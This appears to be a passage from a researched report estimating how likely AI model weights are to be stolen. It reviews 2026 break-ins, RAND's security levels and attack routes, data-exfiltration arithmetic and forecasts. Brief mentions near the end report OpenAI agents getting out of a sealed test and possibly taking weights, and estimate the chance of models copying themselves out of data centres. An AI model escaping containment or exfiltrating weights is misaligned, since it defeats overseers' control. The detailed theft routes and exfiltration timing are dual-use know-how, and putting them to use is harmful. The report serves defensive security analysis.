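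If the risk of theft in 2026 was three times as high as in earlier years, the same 17 company-years without a theft would be consistent with an annual rate of up to 12% before 2026 and 37% in 2026. The factor of three is only an illustration, but it shows how much the bound depends on treating 2020 and 2026 alike.

Better defences could lower the rate. Companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. Brockman describes how OpenAI uses its own models to secure its code, and after the July incident the company planned regular automated tests of its research infrastructure and closer monitoring. Nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from these tools, so an estimate for the coming years should have a wider range than the historical record alone would suggest, and should probably be somewhat higher.

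### Break-ins and near misses in 2026

In four publicly known cases from 2026, people gained more access to a leading AI company or its models than the company intended. In most of these cases, the intruders were not trying to take weights.

**Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview.** On 7 April Anthropic announced that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, for defensive work. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that they had used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity (Reuters summary in The Standard, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, 2026).

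ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that the users belonged to a Discord channel for people who look for information about unreleased models, and that they got in partly through an Anthropic contractor's access. They avoided cybersecurity tasks to reduce the risk of detection. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim of access is well supported. The group also claimed to be able to use other unreleased Anthropic models, which is harder to check.

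Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The case was a failure of API controls, not an escape. Still, a group of enthusiasts evaded the restrictions on one of the year's most closely controlled models and kept using it for two weeks before the public heard about it.

**Hacktron at OpenAI.** On 25 July researchers from Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity start-up, broke into OpenAI's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. They got into an employee's ChatGPT account and through it reached the company's internal code on GitHub, according to NDTV Profit's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* adds that the account was also linked to OpenAI's Slack and email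 systems.

The researchers proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's private code to prove they had got in. They say they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code, and reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. Hacktron made the break-in public on X on 18 September, almost eight weeks after it happened.

The researchers say the attack on OpenAI took an AI agent a few days and people a few hours. It was part of a two-month project in which three researchers also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. They spent less than $3,000 on AI models, not counting the value of their own time and skill. Their first attempts, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mostly failed. They succeeded after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, using a less restricted version that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. An ordinary customer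 would have had more trouble getting the same help.

Hacktron sells security services, so it benefits from publicity about how easily AI can break into companies. However, OpenAI did not dispute the main facts. It thanked the researchers and said that it had fixed the vulnerabilities. In NDTV Profit's report, neither side mentions weights. Companies don't normally keep a large model's weights with its code, so access to the code doesn't by itself give access to the weights. But an intruder can learn a good deal from the code about how a company stores and runs its models. Because the researchers chose to stop, it is impossible to say how much further they could have gone.

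**Cathedral at Anthropic.** In early October Cathedral, a start-up only a few months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal data and messaging systems. Cathedral was taking part in a bug bounty programme, and its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration had set up to cut federal spending. Its researchers tried for several days to get in through Anthropic's own software and failed. They then tried the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours.

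TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and salary and job offer details. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems in sales, human resources and IT. Those systems held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners.

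According to the most detailed summary of the Washington Post's story, in the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach customers' messages, Claude's answers, source code or model weights, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. It took the affected services offline and restored them only after the vendors had confirmed the repairs. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day.

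Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Outsiders can't settle this dispute. But if Anthropic relied on Cathedral's report to learn what Cathedral had done, and the report was incomplete, then Anthropic's statement about the weights depends on its own logs being complete. TechRadar quotes a security executive, Darin Fredde, who credits Anthropic for its monitoring and response but wants independent verification that it has closed the routes.

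Cathedral has a large commercial stake in alarm about AI security. According to Inc. Russia, investors value it at $1.4 billion, three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with it, and it was working with the administration on simulations of AI-related attacks. An anonymous senior official in the same administration said if such a new company could get in, China would probably have little difficulty. That worry is reasonable for the sales and personnel systems, but it goes well beyond what Cathedral showed about the weights. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI start-up Cognition, called the findings serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

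The 12-hour figure also leaves out the days that Cathedral's researchers spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Those failed attempts are the only evidence from an outside attacker that Anthropic's own systems are harder to enter than the software it buys.

**The OpenAI engineer.** On 30 September a specialist team searching for surveillance equipment found a recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The company said an employee had planted it a few days earlier. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has tested the allegations.

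The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which later recorded him checking where the device had been. OpenAI also said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders around the building. The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted to do with the recordings.

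OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This does not rule out theft, and the FBI was still investigating. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) notes that the lack of reported theft leaves some questions about the case open. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, and the company restricted his access in stages to avoid disturbing the investigation.

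If the charge is accurate, someone with an employee's access to OpenAI chose to record conversations. He may have had no way to reach the weights from the product team. He may also have wanted research ideas and business plans, which meetings can reveal but the weights do not contain. Or he may have been trying to learn who could reach the weights. OpenAI found the device within days, which counts in favour of its defences, but they had failed to stop him from planting it.

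### Why no theft has come to light

One explanation is that companies guard the weights much better than their ordinary business systems. The Cathedral case fits this best. The testers could not get in through Anthropic's own software, and the outside software they entered held salaries and messages but, according to Anthropic, gave them no route to code or weights. A company can accept some risk in its sales systems and focus its security effort on the few machines that hold the weights. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted by TechRadar, is more pessimistic, arguing that a company is only as secure as its weakest supplier. This is true of the systems a supplier can reach, but a well-designed network does not give suppliers access to the weights.

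The other explanation is that nobody in the public record was both able to steal weights and trying to. Hacktron had three researchers and stopped once it had proved its point. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. The Mythos users were enthusiasts who wanted to try a new model. The engineer allegedly wanted to hear what people said in meetings. More capable attackers exist. Tom's Hardware mentions that hackers linked to China had recently used AI to run an attack on Taiwan's government from start to finish. A government operation against an AI company would use more people and time than were involved in any of the four cases, and it would try to leave no trace. If one has taken place, the public would probably not know whether it succeeded.

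The two explanations are compatible, but one has better evidence. The claim that companies guard the weights well rests mainly on their own statements and on Cathedral's few days of failure. Those statements may be accurate, but each company has a strong interest in reassuring customers and investors. The lack of a serious, visible attempt on the weights is easier to establish, because the testers' accounts and other reporting show what these people were after.

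Stealing weights takes two steps, getting into the company and then reaching the weights and copying them out. The 2026 cases suggest that the first step is now fairly easy, since two small start-ups broke into two of the leading developers within about three months. The second step is almost untested. Even if both intruders tried to take the weights and failed, the 95% upper bound on an intruder's chance of success would be 78%.

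The best evidence about the second step would be a test in which skilled attackers could target the weights directly and an independent body published the result. Complete answers to Khanna's letters would also help, because they could show how many serious attempts the companies have seen and stopped. If the companies have stopped many, their record of no confirmed thefts is much more impressive than it now appears. If they have seen none, either attackers have not started yet or the companies are failing to notice them.

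## Security assessments: who could take the weights and what would stop them

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that the weights are hard to steal. Security researchers have also listed the ways to take the weights, judged who could manage each one, and worked out which defences would stop them. The most detailed public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research organisation RAND published in May 2024. People in the field now commonly use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a company protects its weights.

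RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and collected published cases of past break-ins. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security officials, and the rest came mainly from the security industry and independent research. One of the report's six authors worked for Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which sells security assessments to AI developers, so he stood to gain if developers took the threat seriously. Most of the past attacks the report describes are public, so anyone can check them.

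### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It matches each class to the security level that should stop it.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
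| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

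RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class of attacker because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences differ. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access to the company's systems.

The two state classes differ mostly in priority. According to RAND, a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A leading AI company should therefore expect to be a target of OC4 operations, but would face an OC5 operation only if a state ranked the weights among its few most important goals.

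### Which routes each attacker could use

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights. It included a route if there was evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that attackers had used it in secret. The experts scored each class of attacker's chance of success on each route from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

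| Kind of route | Number of routes | Scores for a criminal group (OC3) | Scores for a leading state's top priority (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code on the company's machines | 4 | 2 to 4 | 5 |
| Stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials | 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 4 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Going around the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy | 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
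| Attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software | 5 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Physical access, from planted devices to military takeover | 7 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Compromising suppliers | 3 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Recruiting, pressuring or placing people | 5 | 1 to 4 | 5 |

RAND counts distillation as one of the AI-specific routes.

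For a criminal group, 13 of the 38 routes score 4 or 5. Most of them are familiar crimes, such as deceiving staff, exploiting software flaws, getting in through a supplier, bribery and extortion. The number rises to 18 for an ordinary state operation and 29 for a leading state's top-priority operation.

States have the largest advantage over criminal groups in attacks that take time and staff. Getting a spy hired by the company and getting past guards and locked doors each score 1 for a criminal group, 3 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Reaching a network with no outside connection scores only 2 for both criminal groups and ordinary state operations, and 4 for top-priority ones. Disconnecting the weights would therefore be a strong defence against everyone except the few most determined states, but a company that hosts a model has to keep the weights on machines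 that can answer users.

### What the scores leave out

The scores are expert judgments. They do not give the chance that an attacker ends up with the weights, because RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with security at roughly SL1, so a company with better security should be harder to attack than the scores suggest.

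Other features of the method make the scores too low. Each score describes one operation against one target, but a leading AI company may face many attackers. If a route gives a single group a 30% chance of success and five groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. RAND also assumed there are routes its experts didn't know about. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of never became public.

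The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the scores for criminals are more reliable. They also largely agreed on ordinary hacking, the danger from insiders, and how uncertain the AI-specific routes were, but their views on physical access, suppliers and human spies varied widely. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a rough centre of their opinions, not an average.

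The scores also predate AI agents that can do much of an attacker's work. RAND marked seven routes, including social engineering and all the AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly. The three Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026 spent less than $3,000 on AI models, well within the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional. An assessment made now would probably raise several scores for the weaker attackers.

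### Theft by criminals and theft by states

States are better at stealing weights, but a theft by criminals could do more to help a lone attacker make a biological weapon. A state is more likely to keep its copy private, while a criminal group has to earn money from the weights. Selling them, demanding a ransom or renting out a version without safeguards can all give more people access to the model.

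Protection at SL3 would therefore preserve much of the hosting advantage for this kind of misuse, even if it did not keep out the strongest states. The argument is weaker for other harms, because a state could use stolen weights in its own cyber operations or weapons research, where the host's identity checks and filters would have been the only obstacle.

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state steals the weights in secret. A company would find it harder to protect them from its own government if that government were willing to use force or legal pressure against it, and RAND says its scores understate this danger.

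### What each security level requires

SL1 is roughly what a company gets from reputable cloud services and ordinary good practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. RAND expects it to stop only the least capable attackers.

At SL2 the company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. It encrypts them, guards its data centres, logs every sensitive action and pays outsiders to look for flaws. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

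At SL3, the company keeps a small number of copies of the weights in central locations, and staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At least two people have to approve a change to sensitive code. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. An elite outside team tests the defences using an employee's credentials, as an insider would. The company also maintains two independent layers of security, so a failure in one does not expose the weights.

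At SL4, a company plans for a state that may know of many flaws nobody else has found. It puts the weights on physically separate machines, limits outgoing data in hardware, and has four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100 people. SL5 calls for eight layers and a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. It also did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

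The levels are benchmarks rather than a standard that a company can be certified against. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

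### How long a covert copy would take

A leading model's file is too large to memorise like a password, and copying it takes time. Few other secrets give the defender this advantage. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a cap on outgoing data is a promising defence because if, for example, only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, however they got in.

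With no cap, copying a 1.5-terabyte file would take just under two hours at 220 megabytes per second, the speed Shawn Presser got when he downloaded LLaMA.

Suppose a data centre serves one million users a day and sends each of them 1,000 words. At about six bytes a word, that is 6 gigabytes a day. If the company caps outgoing traffic at that amount, a thief would need 250 days to copy the 1,500-gigabyte file. But using the whole allowance would leave none for users, and the company would notice immediately. A thief who hid the copy in a tenth of the traffic would need 2,500 days, or almost seven years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

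The traffic figures are illustrative, and the real time could be much shorter. RAND advises companies to set their caps as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size, because a thief might not need a complete copy. With a tenfold margin, the covert copy in the example takes 250 days instead of 2,500. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression shortens the copying time considerably.

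RAND's caps are much tighter than the one in the example. For SL4, it suggests limiting all the data that leaves the protected machines in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For this file that is 75 gigabytes, which the million users would use up in less than two weeks. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to the service.

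Because text compresses extremely well and weights generally do not, a company that compresses its answers before they leave can set a lower cap on outgoing data without cutting off users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the answers that users see. Very little data then has to leave the machines that hold the stronger model's weights.

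A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a 1.5-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND's higher security levels therefore also ban personal devices near the machines and require regular inspections. The cap also has to apply to all locations combined. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each has its own allowance, ten times as much data can leave.

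### Protecting weights while the model runs

A company can encrypt the weights on disk and while they travel between machines. But the chips need them unencrypted to answer a request, and a hosted model keeps them loaded in the chips' memory for as long as it serves users. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that this makes a running model a particularly good target. The chips often belong to a cloud company, and the weights stay in the same place, unchanged, through millions of requests. Other researchers have shown that someone with access to the hardware or to neighbouring machines could read data from a chip's memory or connections without breaking into the model's own software.

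The main defence is confidential computing. The processor runs approved code in a sealed-off area that other software, including the cloud company's, cannot access. With current NVIDIA chips, data is also encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the AI chips. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technique is important, but in 2024 RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use on AI chips. According to RAND, protecting weights properly also requires that the sealed area resist physical tampering, which the versions for AI chips did not then do, and that the code inside it be able to release answers but never the weights.

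Jain and colleagues describe gaps that remained in confidential computing in 2026. It controls who may read the chip's main memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, so someone who can probe the hardware might still recover the weights. One unprotected machine in the group that runs the model breaks the protection for all of them. Confidential computing also slows the model by roughly 10% to 20%, and Jain and colleagues say most companies still run their models without it.

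Jain and colleagues propose an additional defence called CloakLM, a program that scrambles where the weights sit in memory so that a stolen snapshot contains disconnected fragments. In their own tests on LLaMA and Qwen models, it ran at close to normal speed and made reconstruction much harder. It fails against an intruder who controls the host machine's operating system. They describe their aim as making theft more expensive, not impossible.

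A stronger option would be a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and performs the model's calculations but has no way to output the weights. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities already keep their most sensitive keys in such devices. RAND knew of no version for AI models in 2024, and hard questions remain about how thousands of these devices could work together quickly enough to run a large model.

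*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers ranked confidential computing fourth and the tamper-proof device eighth among the field's most important unfinished work. Confidential computing did not make the group's separate list of the ten most cost-effective measures. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, a conflict the paper discloses. These protections are mostly plans, so an estimate of the risk in 2026 should assume they reduce it only a little.

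### What developers say they do

Anthropic has made some of the most detailed public claims. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing traffic. It aimed these measures mainly at capable non-state attackers, and left targeted attacks by the strongest states and the most sophisticated insiders out of scope. The goal was therefore close to SL3, but without full protection against insiders.

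Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short, and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Outsiders can therefore no longer assume that Anthropic would stop building more dangerous models if its weight security lagged, though its security could still be strong without the promise.

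OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against malicious outsiders and insiders, and against the company's own models if they misbehave. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's highest cyber risk level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay for security, but not how well the new controls would stop a thief.

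Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help people with little expertise cause mass casualties with biological or similar weapons. SL2 does not cover insiders or criminal syndicates, though Google may do much more in practice. The framework recommends higher levels for models that could speed up AI research.

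These are all companies' statements about their own aims or actions. None of the three has published an independent audit of which security level its weights have reached. Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs to develop methods for auditing AI companies.

Legislators have begun to require more disclosure, but mostly without setting a minimum level of protection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally and then to follow that plan. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must protect against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems, and must describe their security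 measures to the European AI Office.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help an insider get around them. Some of the best evidence about these defences may therefore never become public.

### What levels the companies reach

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gives the clearest public estimate. She thought most frontier AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. She said that companies do not publish their levels and that this was her own assessment. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028. She was also arguing for more security, so she had a reason to stress the gaps.

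Her estimate is now well over a year old, and companies have had time and strong reasons to improve. In July 2026 RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report about protecting the research ideas behind models instead of the weights. RAND says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This fits Thiergart's estimate for SL1 and SL2 but gives no information about SL3.

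If Thiergart was right, most companies in mid-2025 were well protected against lone professional hackers, but not reliably protected against criminal syndicates or their own employees, and even less so against states.

Stronger protection for weights also leaves research ideas open to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them. Because these ideas may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, a cap on outgoing data does little to protect them. Like distillation, stealing ideas doesn't take the weights from the developer, but it could shorten the control window.

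### Why every extra copy adds risk

A company needs more than one copy of a model's weights. RAND considers five settings in which the company has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's own machines. Each has different staff and equipment, and an attacker needs to succeed in only one setting.

Copies that the security team has forgotten are especially dangerous. They may be backups, files left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted. Finding one scores 3 for a criminal group and 5 even for an ordinary state operation. RAND gives examples from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop holding personal data on millions of US veterans and military personnel. In 2017, a Heathrow employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of the airport's security patrols and of plans to protect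 the Queen. Thiergart said that AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops in 2025, although she expected this to become rarer.

Serving the model to the public adds the most copies of the weights. During training, Jain and colleagues explain, the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is in use, the company makes many identical copies and runs them for long periods in different places, on rented hardware it can't fully inspect. In October 2023 OpenAI said it distributed unreleased weights only to Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A company that rents chips from several cloud providers must trust more organisations, each with its own staff and suppliers.

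Government sites also add copies of the weights, though not necessarily poorly protected ones. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. A national weapons laboratory may well guard a copy better than a commercial data centre does, though the company has less control over it.

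Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, usually add less risk because they can do much of their work through an API without holding the weights. OpenAI gave this as a reason for offering outsiders access to its best models only through an API. An evaluator who needs the weights, for example to study the model's inner workings, would add another place where they must be protected. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out access to the weights by third-party services.

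Staff also have access to a model long before the public does. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers also keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards, for research and testing. A thief who took one of these would not need to remove its refusals. However, they think a model used only internally is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and may be harder.

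When sites differ in quality, the weakest can account for most of the risk. Suppose a company keeps its weights at ten well-guarded sites, each with a 0.5% chance of losing them in a year, and at one weaker site with a 10% chance. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one loses the weights is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 14%. Halving the risk at all ten good sites reduces this to about 12%, while closing the weak site reduces it to about 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a company can often reduce the risk more cheaply by finding and removing its least secure copies than by adding protection to its most secure ones.

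## Stated probabilities and the record of other guarded secrets

RAND's scores and the break-ins of 2026 suggest who could steal a model's weights, but not how often to expect a theft. A few forecasters and researchers have estimated probabilities, but for different events and over periods from eight months to five years, so comparing them requires converting each one to a yearly rate.

If the risk of theft is constant and the chance of at least one theft in *T* years is *p*, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*, where ln is the natural logarithm. In an online discussion of AI security, one participant defined state-proof security as protection that gives even a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The chance of theft is then 10 to 20%, and the rate is between −ln(0.9)/2 and −ln(0.8)/2, or about 5 to 11% a year. A rate this low is close to the chance of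 a theft within one year, but a rate of 81% a year means a 56% chance.

That definition is a goal for a company under heavy attack, not an estimate of the risk any company faces. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years. If they are right, the rate under a top-priority attack is above 11% whatever the company does.

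*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, sets a weaker standard. It counts weights as secure against a class of attacker if an attempt to steal them in under two months has a 95% chance of failing. An attacker who kept trying with the same chance of success would succeed at a rate of about 31% a year and have a 46% chance of getting the weights within two years. Two people who both call a company secure against the strongest states can therefore mean theft rates that differ by a factor of three to six.

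### Forecasts and polls

Metaculus is a site that collects probability forecasts from volunteers. Its question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) was about whether OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with researchers on request, would leak. *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a set of Metaculus questions chosen with writers at the news site Vox, included one about weights from any frontier lab.

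Manifold is a similar site where people bet play money. Traders there have bet on *Will a major AI lab announce...* and *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...*, both about thefts that become public. Dean also published a poll of people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
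| Metaculus, 57 forecasters | Question opened May 2022 | Leak or hack makes OPT-175B public | End of 2022 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Poll published by Dean, 27 answers | November 2024 | A state steals a US company's frontier weights | End of 2029 | 78% agreed that this was "most likely" | At least 14% for the typical respondent |
| Metaculus, 6 forecasters | December 2024 | Anyone steals or leaks weights of any frontier lab's system | End of 2029 | 65% | 21% |
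| Manifold, 3 traders | December 2025 | Public attribution of a theft to a Russian actor | End of 2029 | 50% | 17% |
| Manifold, 36 traders | May 2026 | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that a cyberattack took weights | End of 2026 | 41% | 81% |

Apart from the OPT-175B figure, these rates apply to the whole industry. If four companies shared the 21% rate equally, each would face about 5% a year. At that rate, there was a 41% chance of seeing no confirmed theft in 17 company-years, so the record doesn't contradict the forecast. But the forecast is the median of only six volunteers' estimates, which is weak evidence for any number. It also covers leaks as well as thefts, and the stolen model doesn't have to be current or dangerous.

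Manifold's 41% is much harder to believe. Shared among four companies, it implies a risk of about 20% a year each, which would make the chance of 17 company-years without a confirmed theft about 3%. Even if the risk rose sharply during 2026, a victim would still have to notice a theft and announce it, and no theft had been confirmed by the end of November. Part of the 41% may reflect the possibility that older thefts will be disclosed, because the market had been open for more than two years and would count a theft from that time even if it was disclosed late.

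The market was also easy to move. One automated trader pushed the price from 43% to 40% with a bet of 78 units of play money. That trader estimated the probability at 18% and another at about 25%, which convert to industry rates of 31% and 44%. The second trader partly justified its estimate by citing Dean's forecast, which puts the theft in 2027, so these numbers are not independent. The Russian market had only three traders, and its price of 50% may be its starting price.

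The 78% in the workshop poll is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not the probability of theft. If "most likely" means more likely than not, the typical respondent put the chance above 50%, which gives the table's minimum of 14% a year. People who attend an AI security workshop probably worry about theft more than most experts do, but they may also know more about it.

The question about OPT-175B is the only one of these whose deadline has passed. Nobody leaked the model in time, which fits the forecast of 1% but would also fit a forecast of 20%. The 1% was also the final forecast. If the volunteers reached it only as the deadline approached, they had in mind a yearly rate above 1.5%. Two months after the question closed, an applicant apparently leaked LLaMA within a week of receiving it from Meta, which had shared it in much the same way as OPT-175B. For weights that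 a company sends to outsiders, 1.5% a year was almost certainly too low.

Like the record of past thefts, these forecasts count only thefts that become known. In January 2025 Dean polled ten people at a second workshop, who gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering within a month if a state had stolen frontier weights. If only half of all thefts became known, a forecast of 21% a year for known thefts would mean 42% a year for all thefts.

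In September 2026, 14 volunteers answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027...* gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that OpenAI's agents had taken any of its weights during the Hugging Face attack. The formula doesn't apply here because the theft had either already happened or not, so there is no period over which to spread the risk. The forecasters presumably thought the chance of a theft was somewhat above 7%, since one could have happened without being confirmed by then.

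### The theft in *AI 2027*

In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. He assumes that the company's security has only just reached the level needed to stop criminal groups and insiders, and that the theft prompts a crash programme with government help. He gives no probability for this scenario.

Others can check some of the estimates behind it. Dean expected the leading model's file to grow from 4 terabytes at the end of 2025 to 10 terabytes in April 2027, then shrink as companies learned to get the same ability from smaller models. Copying 10 terabytes in two months takes only about 2 megabytes a second, which staff at a busy data centre could easily overlook if they did not cap outgoing traffic.

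Dean also adjusted some of the workshop's figures to fit the scenario. The ten participants gave a 42% chance that a computing cluster on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028, whereas Dean predicted that the leading project would protect its weights at that level by about the end of 2027. He attributed the change to the scenario's faster AI progress and greater government involvement. The adjustment is reasonable for keeping the scenario consistent, but it means the scenario adds little evidence beyond the polls.

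Dean separately estimated the chance that a model could copy itself out of its data centre. He put it below 1% through December 2026 and at 30% for the strongest American model a year later. He made these estimates before OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test in July 2026, and an estimate made now would probably be higher for 2026.

### Warnings without numbers

On 16 April 2026, the House select committee on China held a hearing on how China acquires American AI. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, told the committee that the US was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to take them (House Select Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026).

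Mahmood's statement implies that a serious attempt by Beijing would have a high chance of success, but it cannot be converted to a yearly rate of theft because he gave no indication of how often Beijing would make one. The yearly rate is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a 90% chance of success, one attempt every 20 years on average gives a rate of 4.5% a year, and one every two years gives 45%.

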